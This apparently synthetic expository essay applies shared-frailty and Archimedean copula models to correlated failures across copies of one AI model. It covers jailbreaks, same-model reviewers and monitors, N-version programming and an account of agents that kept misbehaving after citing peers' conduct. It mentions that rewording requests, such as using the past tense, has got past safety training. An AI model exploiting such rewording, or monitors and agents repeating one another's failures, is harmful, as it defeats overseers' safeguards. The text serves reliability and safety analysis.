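# Shared frailty and Archimedean copulas as models of correlated failure across copies of one AI model

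## What it means for copies of one model to fail together

Companies run each AI language model as thousands of simultaneous copies, all of which share the model's weaknesses. Failures across the copies are correlated when one copy's failure on a request makes another copy more likely to fail on the same request. Similar patterns appear in survival analysis, the study of how long people live or machines run before they break down. Twins tend to die at similar ages, and pumps from one faulty batch tend to break down around the same time. A standard model gives the members of such a group a shared frailty, an unobserved risk factor that multiplies each member's failure rate. Every model of this kind yields an Archimedean copula, a particularly simple type of rule for combining separate probabilities into a joint one. Shared frailty models might also describe failures across copies of an AI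 model.

### Weights, copies and sampling

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in its neural network. Training adjusts the weights, and the developer then saves them in a file. To serve customers, the developer loads that file onto many groups of chips at once. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in a comment that Willison (2024) reproduced that the file never changes once loaded, and that every server loads the same file and runs "exactly the same software".

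A copy is one running instance of a model, with the same weights as every other copy. A server usually works on many conversations at a time, and each counts as a copy. Copies differ mostly in the text in front of them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how it wants its models to behave, distinguishes operators, the businesses that build products on the model, from users, the people who talk to it. An operator typically gives its instructions in a system prompt, a text that comes before the conversation and that the user may never see. For example, an airline's system prompt might tell the model not to discuss the weather. Every copy in the airline's service then has that system prompt, while a copy in a coding tool has the same weights but a different prompt.

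The software around a model can differ as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that adds a chat interface, content processing and web access. Some systems also filter out harmful inputs or outputs, so a weakness shared by all copies of a model may not do the same damage in every system.

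Identical copies can give different answers to the same text because a model normally picks its words at random. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token and adds it to the text. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the draw is by making each token's probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the token's score. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that opens a refusal and one that opens a harmful answer, and the refusal scores higher by 2. The refusal then has a probability of about 88% at temperature 1, 98% at temperature 0.5 and 73% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the higher-scoring token approaches 100%, so all copies with the same input should in principle produce the same answer.

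Random sampling therefore makes copies less correlated, but every copy still draws from probabilities set by the same weights. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Wu and colleagues on how little a single model's outputs vary. They found that the code a model wrote was less varied than the code in its training set, and that changing the temperature or the prompt did not fix this.

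### Jailbreaks, task errors and the marginal failure rate

Two kinds of failure matter here, jailbreaks and task errors. In a jailbreak, the model gives a harmful answer that its developer trained it to refuse, usually because someone has disguised or reworded the request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions requests that got past safety training merely by using the past tense. A task error is a wrong result in ordinary work, such as a legal brief that cites a precedent that does not exist, or code with a bug. Task errors can happen without anyone looking for them, whereas a jailbreak often begins with a person who is searching for one and can send a wording that worked once to as many copies as they like.

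Tests of AI models mostly report how often failures occur. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. When such a figure describes a single model, it is a marginal failure rate, the probability that one copy fails, considered on its own. It does not show whether a second copy would fail on the same questions. That depends on the copies' joint behaviour, meaning the probability of every possible combination of failures and successes, of which there are four for two copies and 1,024 for ten.

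*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) makes the same point about benchmarks for AI agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The success rates in these benchmarks are marginals, and they do not determine how a system of several agents will perform.

### A thousand copies that each fail 1% of the time

Suppose that 1,000 copies receive the same request, picked at random from a large collection, and that each copy fails with probability 1%. The expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. Dependence between the failures doesn't change this, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

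If the copies fail independently, the chance that none of them fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, so at least one failure is almost certain. The chance that all 1,000 fail is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero.

If instead all the copies fail on the same requests, 1% of requests produce 1,000 failures each and the other 99% produce none. The average is still 10 failures per request, but the chance of at least one failure has dropped to 1%, and the chance that all 1,000 copies fail has risen to 1%.

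If two copies each fail with probability p and their failures have covariance c, both fail with probability p² + c, and at least one fails with probability 2p − p² − c. A positive c, which means the failures tend to coincide, therefore raises the chance of a double failure and lowers the chance of any failure by the same amount. For N copies, positive dependence can mean that the probability that all fail is at least pᴺ and the probability that none fails is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. These bounds are the probabilities under independence, so at least one failure is no more likely than it would be if the copies failed independently.

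Real copies presumably fall somewhere between failing independently and always failing together, and they can do so in more than one way. The two middle rows of the table are invented cases with the same marginal failure rate of 1%.

| How the failures are linked | Two given copies both fail | At least one of 1,000 fails | All 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01% | 99.996% | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ |
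| One request in 10 is risky, and on it each copy fails independently with probability 10%; no copy fails on the rest | 0.1% | 10% | 10⁻¹⁰⁰¹ |
| One request in 1,090 defeats every copy; on the rest each copy fails independently with probability 1/110 | 0.1% | 99.99% | 0.09% |
| All copies act as one | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Testing copies in pairs would not distinguish the two middle cases. In both, each copy fails 1% of the time, and any two copies fail together 0.1% of the time, ten times as often as they would if failures were independent. But among a thousand copies, in the case with risky requests, at least one copy fails on 10% of requests, and they never all fail together. In the case with a rare request that defeats every copy, at least one copy fails on nearly every request, and all of them fail together on about one request in 1,090. Predicting what a thousand copies will do therefore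 requires an assumption about the whole joint distribution, which a copula supplies.

### Which outcome does the harm

Whether dependence between copies helps or hurts depends on the type of harm. If the harm comes from a single dangerous answer getting out, such as instructions for making a weapon, one failure does nearly all the damage. Positive dependence helps in this case, at least when requests arrive at random. It helps much less against an attacker who can choose the requests. If all copies respond identically and each request has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who tries 100 unrelated requests still has about a 63% chance of success, and can then use the successful wording on any copy.

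Other harms grow with the number of copies that fail at once. A service that gives everyone who asks in a given week the same bad advice about a drug causes a public health problem, whereas giving it to one patient would be a single mistake. Askell and colleagues note that errors may "compound or be duplicated across conversations" and so become harder to correct. They suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, since its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices", which treats the copies as acting as one, in the terms of the example above.

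A false assumption of independence is most misleading when copies of a model serve as redundant checkers. Suppose three copies review each proposed action, the majority decides, and each copy wrongly approves 1% of bad actions. If their errors are independent, the majority approves about 0.03% of bad actions. If the copies always make the same errors, the majority approves 1%, and the second and third copies add expense without reducing the error rate.

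*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) applies this to Byzantine fault tolerance, a family of methods that let a network of at least 3f + 1 computers keep working when up to f of them are faulty. The guarantee holds whatever causes the faults, provided there are no more than f at a time. Independence makes it reasonable to expect that few, but the expectation is unsafe when the computers run validators from one model family, because a bias in the training data or a weakness in the prompt can make all of them fail in the same way.

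Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that an agent that reviews another agent's work is very often the same model with a different prompt. Multiplying the two failure rates will then overestimate how much the reviewer helps. In their main experiment, two copies of one model both failed on 90.0% of the tasks on which at least one failed.

Using different models does not make failures independent, as a hiring experiment by Kim and colleagues shows. They simulated up to 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, all of them would reject about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰). If they all used the same ranking, that share would be 75%. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set of different models, around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, about 60 times the share expected from independent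 decisions.

### The concern in official reports, and the open question

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says in its section on reliability that agents that share a base model or use the same tools "may also exhibit correlated failures", though evidence from deployed systems "remains limited". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) refers to an earlier report by the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research funder, which emphasised the need for methods to detect correlated and compounding failures among agents. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) connects the issue to defence in depth, the practice of stacking several safeguards so that one catches what another misses. This practice relies on the safeguards failing under different conditions, but similar agents may repeat each other's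 errors and oversee each other badly.

William Anderson, a strategist at the same foundation, gives the strongest warning about copies in particular. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses an attack by a group of OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face, and concludes that when one instance of a model starts to misbehave because of something in its context, other instances are likely to follow. Anderson therefore wants every monitor to be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different family. The incident is imperfect evidence for a weakness shared by all copies, because the agents also left messages for one another and some cited their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. Bhardwaj and colleagues, drawing on controlled experiments, write that joint failure among agents with the same base model is "no longer a conjecture".

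The form of the dependence remains unsettled. A shared-frailty model rests on the strong assumption that a single unobserved number, common to all the copies, accounts for the whole link between their failures, so that once that number is fixed the copies fail independently. If this were true of AI models, we could learn a good deal about the behaviour of thousands of copies by testing a modest number. The nearest published test, in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), fits one Archimedean copula, the Clayton copula, to the errors of 67 different models, and does not examine copies of a single model. For copies of one model, we would need to know what the unobserved number represents, and whether it can explain both jailbreaks that succeed on only some attempts and occasions when every copy fails at once.

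## How a shared frailty produces an Archimedean copula

Let T be the time until a unit fails, where a unit can be a patient, a pump or a copy of an AI model. The unit's survival function, S(t), is the probability that T is greater than t. It starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as t increases. For a copy, t might be the number of hours in service or the number of attempts to jailbreak it.

The hazard, h(t), is the rate of failure at time t among units that have survived until then. A pump with a hazard of 0.02 per day that works this morning has about a 2% chance of breaking down by tomorrow morning. The cumulative hazard, H(t), is the hazard added up from time 0 to time t, and it determines the survival function:

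S(t) = exp(−H(t))

At a constant hazard of 0.02 per day, H reaches 0.6 after 30 days, so the probability that the pump lasts that long is exp(−0.6), or about 55%.

### From the frailty to the joint survival function

In a shared-frailty model, units belong to clusters, and each cluster has its own frailty, a positive number Z that all its units share. Unit i in the cluster has the hazard Z·hᵢ(t), where hᵢ is its baseline hazard, the hazard it would have if Z were 1. The baselines can differ from unit to unit, but in a cluster with Z = 2, every unit fails at twice its baseline rate.

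Suppose for a moment that Z is known. Multiplying a hazard by Z also multiplies the cumulative hazard by Z, so unit i survives past time tᵢ with probability exp(−Z·Hᵢ(tᵢ)). The model assumes that units in a cluster fail independently once Z is fixed, so the probability that all n of them survive is the product of these terms:

exp(−Z·[H₁(t₁) + … + Hₙ(tₙ)])

Since Z is in fact unknown, the next step is to average this expression over the distribution of Z. The average of exp(−sZ), as a function of s, is the Laplace transform of Z, written ψ(s). The cumulative hazards add up inside the exponential, and their sum takes the place of s:

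P(all n units survive) = ψ(H₁(t₁) + … + Hₙ(tₙ))

For a single unit the same reasoning gives Sᵢ(tᵢ) = ψ(Hᵢ(tᵢ)), which is the unit's marginal survival function. Running this backwards gives Hᵢ(tᵢ) = ψ⁻¹(Sᵢ(tᵢ)), and putting that into the joint formula removes the baseline hazards altogether:

P(all n units survive) = ψ(ψ⁻¹(S₁(t₁)) + … + ψ⁻¹(Sₙ(tₙ)))

Suppose half of clusters have Z = 0.2 and half have Z = 1.8, and two units in the same cluster each have a cumulative baseline hazard of 1. Each unit survives with probability ψ(1) = ½(e^−0.2 + e^−1.8), or 49.2%. Both survive with probability ψ(2) = ½(e^−0.4 + e^−3.6), or 34.9%. If they were independent, both would survive 24.2% of the time.

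### Sklar's theorem and the copula

A copula is a joint distribution function for several numbers that each have a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. It describes how the numbers depend on one another and carries no information about their separate distributions, since these are all the same. Sklar's theorem, which Abe Sklar proved in 1959, shows that every joint distribution splits into its marginals and a copula. McNeil and Nešlehová (2009), in *Multivariate Archimedean copulas, d-monotone functions and ℓ1-norm symmetric distributions*, restate it for survival functions. For any joint survival function there is a copula C such that

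P(all n units survive) = C(S₁(t₁), …, Sₙ(tₙ))

Conversely, any copula combined with any set of marginal survival functions makes a valid joint model. If the marginals are continuous, only one copula fits. When a test records only whether each copy failed, many copulas can fit the same data, and McNeil and Nešlehová refer to "the treacherous world of copulas for discrete random variables".

The shared-frailty formula already has the form that Sklar's theorem requires, with the copula

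C(u₁, …, uₙ) = ψ(ψ⁻¹(u₁) + … + ψ⁻¹(uₙ))

Any copula of this form is Archimedean with generator ψ, though some authors call ψ⁻¹ the generator. The copula depends only on the distribution of Z up to scale, because doubling Z and halving every baseline hazard leaves the model unchanged. It is also exchangeable, meaning that swapping two of its arguments doesn't change its value, although the units' marginals may differ.

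Several people arrived at parts of this result. Clayton (1978), in *Model for Association in Bivariate Life Tables*, modelled pairs of lifetimes to study how chronic disease runs in families, and indicated how the model might extend to larger groups. James Vaupel and colleagues introduced the term frailty in 1979. Bendel, Dobler and Janssen (2014), in *Exponent dependence measures of survival functions and correlated frailty models*, credit the connection with Archimedean copulas to Kimberling (1974), Marshall and Olkin (1988) and Oakes (1989), among others. Oakes worked with pairs, and Yeh (2007), in *The Frailty and the Archimedean Structure of the General Multivariate Pareto Distributions*, writes out the extension to any number of units.

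The frailty also makes large clusters manageable. Prenen, Braekers and Duchateau (2014), in *Extending the Archimedean copula methodology to model multivariate survival data*, note that earlier work had used Archimedean copulas only for clusters of up to four lifetimes, all of the same size. Each of n units either fails during the study or outlasts it, so there are 2ⁿ possible patterns, and each seemed to need its own formula. Under a shared frailty only the number of failures matters, and one integral over Z covers every pattern. Prenen and colleagues could therefore fit a Clayton copula to the time to first insemination in 181 herds of 1 to 174 cows. The same property would let us predict the behaviour of a thousand copies from a test of ten.

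### Why the dependence cannot be negative

For two units, a generator ψ has to fall from 1 to 0 and be convex, which means its slope flattens as it falls. The conditions get stricter as the number of units grows. Kimberling proved that ψ works for every number of units exactly when it is completely monotone, which means it has derivatives of every order and their signs alternate, with the first never positive, the second never negative, and so on. By a classical theorem of Bernstein and Widder, the completely monotone functions that start at 1 are exactly the Laplace transforms of nonnegative random variables. Any Archimedean copula that works for clusters of every size therefore has a shared-frailty representation.

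A shared frailty rules out negative dependence. A higher Z lowers every unit's chance of survival, so the terms exp(−Z·Hᵢ) all fall as Z rises. The average of a product of such terms is at least the product of their averages, so the units survive together at least as often as they would if independent. An early failure in one unit is evidence that Z is high, which raises the estimated risk for the others.

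An Archimedean copula that has to work only up to a given number of units can allow some negative dependence. McNeil and Nešlehová show that Kendall's tau, a measure of association that runs from −1 to 1, must be at least −1/(2n − 3) for any two units in an n-unit Archimedean copula. This limit is −1 for two units, −1/3 for three and about −0.0005 for a thousand. So at the scale on which companies run AI models, an Archimedean copula cannot represent one copy's failure protecting the rest, for example because the developer notices it and fixes the weakness.

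### Gamma and positive stable frailty

The two best-known cases assume different distributions for Z across clusters. A gamma distribution, a common choice for positive quantities, leads to the Clayton copula. With its mean set to 1, the gamma distribution has a single parameter, the variance θ. A larger variance makes clusters differ more and so makes units within a cluster more alike. A positive stable distribution leads to the Gumbel copula. This distribution has a parameter α between 0 and 1 and a tail so heavy that its mean is infinite.

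The table compares the two. For two clusters chosen at random, Kendall's tau is the probability that one cluster has both the longer-lived first unit and the longer-lived second unit, minus the probability that each cluster has one of them. McNeil and Nešlehová give the formula τ = 1 − 4∫s·ψ′(s)² ds for any generator ψ.

| | Gamma frailty (Clayton copula) | Positive stable frailty (Gumbel copula) |
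|---|---|---|
| Generator ψ(s) | (1 + θs)^(−1/θ), with θ > 0 | exp(−s^α), with 0 < α < 1 |
| Copula for two units | (u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ) | exp(−[(−log u)^(1/α) + (−log v)^(1/α)]^α) |
| Independence | as θ approaches 0 | as α approaches 1 |
| Kendall's tau | θ/(θ + 2) | 1 − α |
| Tail dependence in early failure | 0 | 2 − 2^α |
| Tail dependence in long survival | 2^(−1/θ) | 0 |

Tail dependence is the association between extreme outcomes. If one unit is among the first 1% to fail, its partner has some chance of being among them too. The coefficient of tail dependence in early failure is the limit of that chance as the percentage shrinks towards 0. The coefficient for long survival is defined in the same way, using the last units to fail. A coefficient of 0 means that the most extreme outcomes become unrelated in the limit, even if the lifetimes are strongly associated overall.

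The formulas in the last two rows follow from general results in Charpentier and Segers (2009). *Tails of Multivariate Archimedean Copulas* also distinguishes degrees of independence in the limit. In early failure, the Clayton copula belongs to the paper's "near independence" class, where the joint probability of failure shrinks at the same speed as for independent units. The Gumbel copula is less clear-cut in long survival. When τ = 0.5, a unit whose partner is among the longest-lived 0.1% has about a 6% chance of being in that group too, but this chance approaches zero as the group gets smaller.

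A third measure, the cross-ratio, measures how dependence changes over time. For heart disease in fathers and sons, it could be a son's hazard at age 45 if his father fell ill at exactly 50, divided by the son's hazard at 45 if his father was still well at 50. A value of 1 means that the father's illness makes no difference. Clayton introduced the cross-ratio, and Oakes studied it further. *A New Measure of Time Varying Association* describes it as the measure of choice in survival analysis for dependence that changes over time.

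In Clayton's model the cross-ratio is 1 + θ at every pair of ages. For any frailty distribution, the cross-ratio at a given pair of ages is the average of Z² divided by the square of the average of Z, both taken over the clusters whose two members have survived to those ages. Clusters with high frailty drop out first, so the average Z among the rest falls. With a gamma distribution, the spread of Z shrinks in proportion to its average, so the ratio stays the same.

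Under positive stable frailty, the ratio starts very large and then falls. With τ = 0.5 it equals 1 + 1/(−log S), where S is the probability that both units have survived. The ratio is about 1,000 when 99.9% of pairs are intact and about 2 when 37% are. An early failure is therefore much stronger evidence of a bad cluster than a late failure is.

### Same copula, different marginals

A gamma frailty produces a Clayton copula. In *Frailty Models and Copulas*, Goethals, Janssen and Duchateau (2008) argue that the frailty model and the copula model have identical copula functions but model the marginals differently, so the common claim that the two models are the same is only half right.

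Goethals and colleagues use the example of 106 dogs with fractures, where the time to diagnosis of healing was measured once by X-ray and once by ultrasound. A copula model specifies the marginals directly, and they chose Weibull distributions, which have survival function exp(−λt^ρ). A frailty model instead specifies the hazards for a given Z. If those are Weibull hazards, averaging over a gamma frailty gives the marginal survival function (1 + θλt^ρ)^(−1/θ), which is not Weibull.

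When ρ is greater than 1, as it was for the dogs, the Weibull hazard in the copula model rises forever, whereas the marginal hazard in the frailty model rises to a peak and then declines because the remaining clusters increasingly have low frailty. The frailty model's marginals also contain θ, so the frequency of failure over time provides information about how strongly failures are linked, while in a copula model the two are separate.

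For the dogs this mattered little: θ was 0.91 in the frailty model, and 0.89 (two-stage fitting) or 1.07 (one-stage fitting) in the copula model. It mattered more in a later example from *Frailties and copulas, not two of a kind* (Goethals, Janssen and Duchateau, 2012), which used data from a malaria trial. In each of 150 villages, one child received a bednet and another did not, and both were followed for up to 400 days. The estimate of θ was 0.54 in the frailty model and 1.02 in the Clayton copula model, which correspond to Kendall's taus of 0.21 and 0.34. The estimated effect of the bednet also differed. Both models used the same copula function on the same children, and Goethals, Janssen and Duchateau attribute the gap to the marginals.

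The one exception is when the hazards for a given Z are Weibull and the frailty is positive stable. The marginals are then Weibull too, and the two models coincide. In all other cases, an estimate of θ for copies of an AI model would mean little without a description of the marginal model.

### Rare failures

Developers are often most interested in rare failures, and for these the choice of frailty distribution matters a great deal. Suppose that two copies each have a 0.1% chance of failing by some fixed time, so each survives with probability 0.999. If Kendall's tau is 0.5 under both frailties, then θ = 2 and α = 0.5. The probability that both copies fail is 1 − 2 × 0.999 + C(0.999, 0.999).

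With gamma frailty and θ = 2, C(0.999, 0.999) = (2 × 0.999⁻² − 1)^(−1/2), or 0.998003. Both copies then fail with probability 0.000003. If one copy has failed, the probability that the other has failed is about 0.3%, three times the marginal rate. This factor of three is the cross-ratio, 1 + θ.

With positive stable frailty, C(0.999, 0.999) = 0.999^√2, or 0.998586. Both copies fail with probability 0.000586. Given that one copy has failed, the probability that the other has also failed is 59%.

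This gap narrows as failures become more common. At a marginal failure rate of 50%, if the first copy has failed, the second has also failed with probability 76% under gamma frailty and 75% under positive stable frailty. At a marginal rate of 10%, the probabilities are 25% and 62%, and at 1% they are 3% and 59%. A test on tasks that copies fail half the time could hardly distinguish the two models, even though their probabilities differ by a factor of almost 200 in the rare case above.

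The difference comes from the upper tail of Z, or how often very large values occur. When failures are rare, the cumulative baseline hazard H is tiny, so a cluster's members are likely to fail only if Z is huge. In the gamma model H is about 0.001, so a copy has an even chance of failing only if Z is near 700. A gamma variable with mean 1 and variance 2 exceeds that value with probability around 10⁻¹⁵². Even among the riskiest 0.1% of clusters, failure probabilities start at only about 1%, so nearly every failure happens by chance in a cluster whose other copies are unlikely to fail.

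In the positive stable model H is about 0.000001, so most clusters are much safer than average. But about one cluster in 1,500 has a Z so large that each copy in it is more likely than not to fail. These clusters account for more than half of all failures. They look almost as if they had suffered a common shock, a single event that makes every exposed copy fail. The infinite mean of Z causes no difficulty, since a copy's probability of failure can't exceed 1 however large Z is.

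*Intermediate Tail Dependence* (Hua and Joe, 2012) covers the cases between these extremes. It measures how heavy the tail of Z is by how many moments of Z (averages of its powers) are finite. When H is small, each copy fails with probability roughly Z·H. If Z has finite variance, two copies both fail with probability about H² times the average of Z². The chance of a second failure given a first is then the marginal rate times a constant, so it approaches zero as failures get rarer.

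If the frailty has a finite mean but infinite variance, the chance of a second failure given a first still falls to zero as failures become rarer, but more slowly. Hua and Joe give the inverse-gamma frailty, the reciprocal of a gamma variable, as one example. If its shape parameter is 1.5, the probability that both copies fail is roughly proportional to the marginal failure rate raised to the power 1.5. Making failures 100 times rarer would then reduce the chance of a second failure given a first by a factor of about 10. If the frailty's tail is heavy enough to make the mean infinite, as in the positive stable case, that chance approaches a positive value.

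To determine which of these tails is right for copies, we need to know how often the worst clusters occur and how badly copies do in them. We can't determine it from evidence about ordinary failures.

### Modelling survival or modelling failure

So far the copula has joined probabilities of survival, which is natural when Z multiplies a hazard. The same copula can also join probabilities of failure, in which case Hua and Joe call the shared variable a resilience. Let G be a copy's probability of failing by a given time when Z = 1. For other values of Z the probability is G^Z, so a copy with G = 10% fails with probability 1% in a cluster where Z = 2. A higher Z now makes every copy in the cluster less likely to fail. The probability that all n copies fail by that time is ψ(ψ⁻¹(F₁) + … + ψ⁻¹(Fₙ)), where Fᵢ is copy i's marginal probability of failure.

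The switch leaves Kendall's tau unchanged but reverses the tails. A Clayton copula has strong dependence where its arguments are close to 0, which means very long survival if they are survival probabilities and rare failures if they are failure probabilities. With failure probabilities, joint failure depends on how often Z is close to 0. The gamma distribution with θ = 2 puts a lot of probability there, while the positive stable distribution puts almost none. *Tail Dependence of Multivariate Archimedean Copulas* (2024) gives the general rule that the copula's tail near 0 depends on how fast ψ(s) falls for large s, and its tail near 1 depends on how ψ⁻¹ behaves near 1, which corresponds to ψ(s) at small s.

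The next table extends the example to clusters of 1,000 copies. The marginal failure rate is 0.1% in every row, so the expected number of failures is one per cluster. Kendall's tau is 0.5 in every row except the one for independent copies, where it is 0.

| Model | Second copy has failed, given that the first has | At least one of 1,000 fails | All 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent copies | 0.1% | 63% | 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ |
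| Clayton copula for survival | 0.3% | 42% | 10⁻⁴¹⁴ |
| Gumbel copula for survival | 59% | 3% | 0.02% |
| Clayton copula for failure | 71% | 0.3% | 0.003% |
| Gumbel copula for failure | 6% | 7% | 10⁻⁹⁵ |

The two Clayton rows differ more from each other than the first does from independence. With the copula on the survival side, 42% of clusters have at least one failure, and those clusters average between two and three failures. With the copula on the failure side, only about one cluster in 325 has any failures, but those clusters average around 325.

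Bendel and colleagues stress the need to distinguish these constructions, which are easy to confuse because both are named after the same copula. Converting one into the other takes more than a change of parameter. Charpentier and Segers point out that reversing an Archimedean copula in this way generally produces one that is no longer Archimedean.

The right choice for AI models depends on the application. If time matters, for example because an attacker keeps trying until a copy fails, a hazard multiplied by Z is a reasonable starting point, and it leads to the survival construction. A single yes-or-no test has no hazard to scale, so only the mixing distribution matters, meaning the distribution of the failure probability across clusters. Either construction can reproduce any mixing distribution if Z can take any form, but the two give different results once someone assumes a particular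 family for Z, such as the gamma. A paper that fits a Clayton copula to errors therefore needs to specify whether the copula's arguments are probabilities of success or of error before anyone can use the fit to predict rare joint failures.

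## What plays the part of the frailty when the units are copies

In a study of twins, each pair is a cluster, and the frailty stands for whatever genes and upbringing the two have in common. For copies of an AI model, it is less obvious what the clusters are or what the frailty stands for. The case for a shared-frailty model of copies rests on four premises:

1. Copies are exchangeable, so relabelling them does not change the joint distribution of their failures.
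2. Given the shared cause, copies fail independently.
3. The shared cause acts through one number, which multiplies every copy's hazard.
4. Many clusters are available, so we can learn how that number varies between them.

Whether these hold depends on what the shared cause is, and there are three main candidates.

### Weights, requests and deployment conditions

The most obvious thing that copies share is their weights, which are identical, so all the copies of a model form one cluster with one value of Z. Tests of that model, however extensive, cannot show how Z varies between models. They also cannot separate Z from the baseline hazard, because the copies' failure rate depends only on the product of the two.

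Copies with the same weights share a failure rate, and their failures can still be correlated while that rate is unknown. Suppose a new model fails on either 0.1% or 1.9% of requests, with both rates equally likely. Two copies working on unrelated requests both fail with probability ½(0.001² + 0.019²), or 0.018%, nearly twice the 0.01% expected from independent copies that fail 1% of the time. This correlation disappears once tests reveal the true rate.

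Requests are more useful clusters. If 1,000 copies receive the same request, its subject and wording affect all of them, and a developer can test thousands of requests. Requests also differ a great deal in how often copies fail on them. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that starts off the random draws). The model refused 83.1% of the time, partly complied 10.9% and fully complied 5.9%. On 68% of the prompts, it made the same decision all 20 times. If every prompt had the same 83.1% chance of a refusal, only about 2.5% of prompts would produce 20 identical decisions (0.831²⁰).

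Under the original judge, 32% of prompts produced at least one change of decision, and with a different AI model as the judge, 27.3% did. Both figures are far from what we would expect if all prompts were equally risky.

The remaining candidate for the frailty is deployment conditions, such as the system prompt, model version, filter settings and server load. These can affect copies that are doing unrelated work. A request-level frailty predicts no correlation between such copies, so it can't explain a day when failures rise across a whole service.

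### Difficult inputs in redundant software

Software engineers developed a request-level model of this sort in the 1980s while studying N-version programming, in which several teams write a program to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the majority output is used. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) asked how well this works when the programs tend to fail on the same inputs. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes their work as the "first major breakthrough" in the statistical modelling of diversity between programs.

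Eckhardt and Lee imagined drawing programs at random from all those that a population of programmers might write. For each input x, let q(x) be the proportion of these programs that fail on it, which later writers call the difficulty of the input. Two programs drawn independently both fail on x with probability q(x)². Averaging over the inputs that arrive in use gives

P(both fail) = E[q²] = (E[q])² + Var(q)

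Here E denotes an average over inputs. The term (E[q])² is the probability under independence, so the excess is the variance of the difficulty. Programs fail independently only if every input that can arise is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins under conditions chosen at random. If both coins have a 40% chance of tails under one condition and 60% under the other, each lands tails half the time, but they both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected under independence.

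The effect can be much larger when failures are rare. In one of their invented examples, no program fails on 98.98% of inputs, and on the rest between 1% and 10% of programs fail. The average failure rate is about 0.02%, but if one program fails, the probability that a second fails on the same input is about 3%. A majority vote needs 17 programs to get its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas a calculation that assumes independence gives five.

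Voting can even increase the error rate. On an input that 60% of programs get wrong, a majority vote of three programs is wrong 65% of the time, and this rate approaches 100% as more programs are added. The same holds for copies of an AI model on any question that the model gets wrong more than half the time, if every wrong answer counts as a vote for failure.

In some ways this model suits copies better than programs. A program doesn't change once written, so two particular programs may have bugs that never coincide, however often bugs coincide on average across the population. A copy samples each answer afresh, so q(x) is the probability that the model's answer to x is a failure, and a developer can estimate it by giving the model x repeatedly.

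Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the experiment at the centre of the debate. Working separately, 27 students at two universities wrote programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million more. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 of these. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if failures were independent.

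Some students made the same mistake. For example, more than one checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, an explanation that Eckhardt and Lee's model formalises. They also warned that their result might not extend to other applications. Proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

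*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The agents worked from the same specification, and 48 of their programs passed the initial tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Programs written by different agents in different programming languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

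This is evidence that difficulty varies for AI models as well as for people. But the experiment produced only one program for each combination of agent, model and programming language, so it does not show how much programs from copies of a single model would vary.

### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

Copies with the same weights, software and prompt differ only in their labels, so exchangeability is the easiest premise to accept. Knight and Leveson's programs were much less alike, since six never failed and one failed 9,656 times. Copies with different system prompts may also fail at different rates, but a developer can avoid this in a test by giving every copy the same system prompt.

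Exchangeability has a strong consequence, which the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved. Take an endless sequence of yes-or-no outcomes whose joint distribution stays the same under any relabelling. De Finetti's theorem says that there is a random number q between 0 and 1 such that, given q, the outcomes are independent and each is a failure with probability q. The probability that k particular copies fail and n − k others do not is therefore

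E[qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ]

The average here is over the mixing distribution of q. If each cluster is a request, q is the request's difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's sense.

De Finetti's theorem can fail for a fixed, finite group. Suppose exactly one of two copies always fails, and each is equally likely to fail. The copies are exchangeable, but their failures have negative covariance. A mixture over a shared failure probability q cannot produce this, because its covariance is Var(q), which is never negative. No third copy could join this pair and keep all three exchangeable. The theorem's requirement of an infinite sequence matters little for AI models, because a developer can always start another copy.

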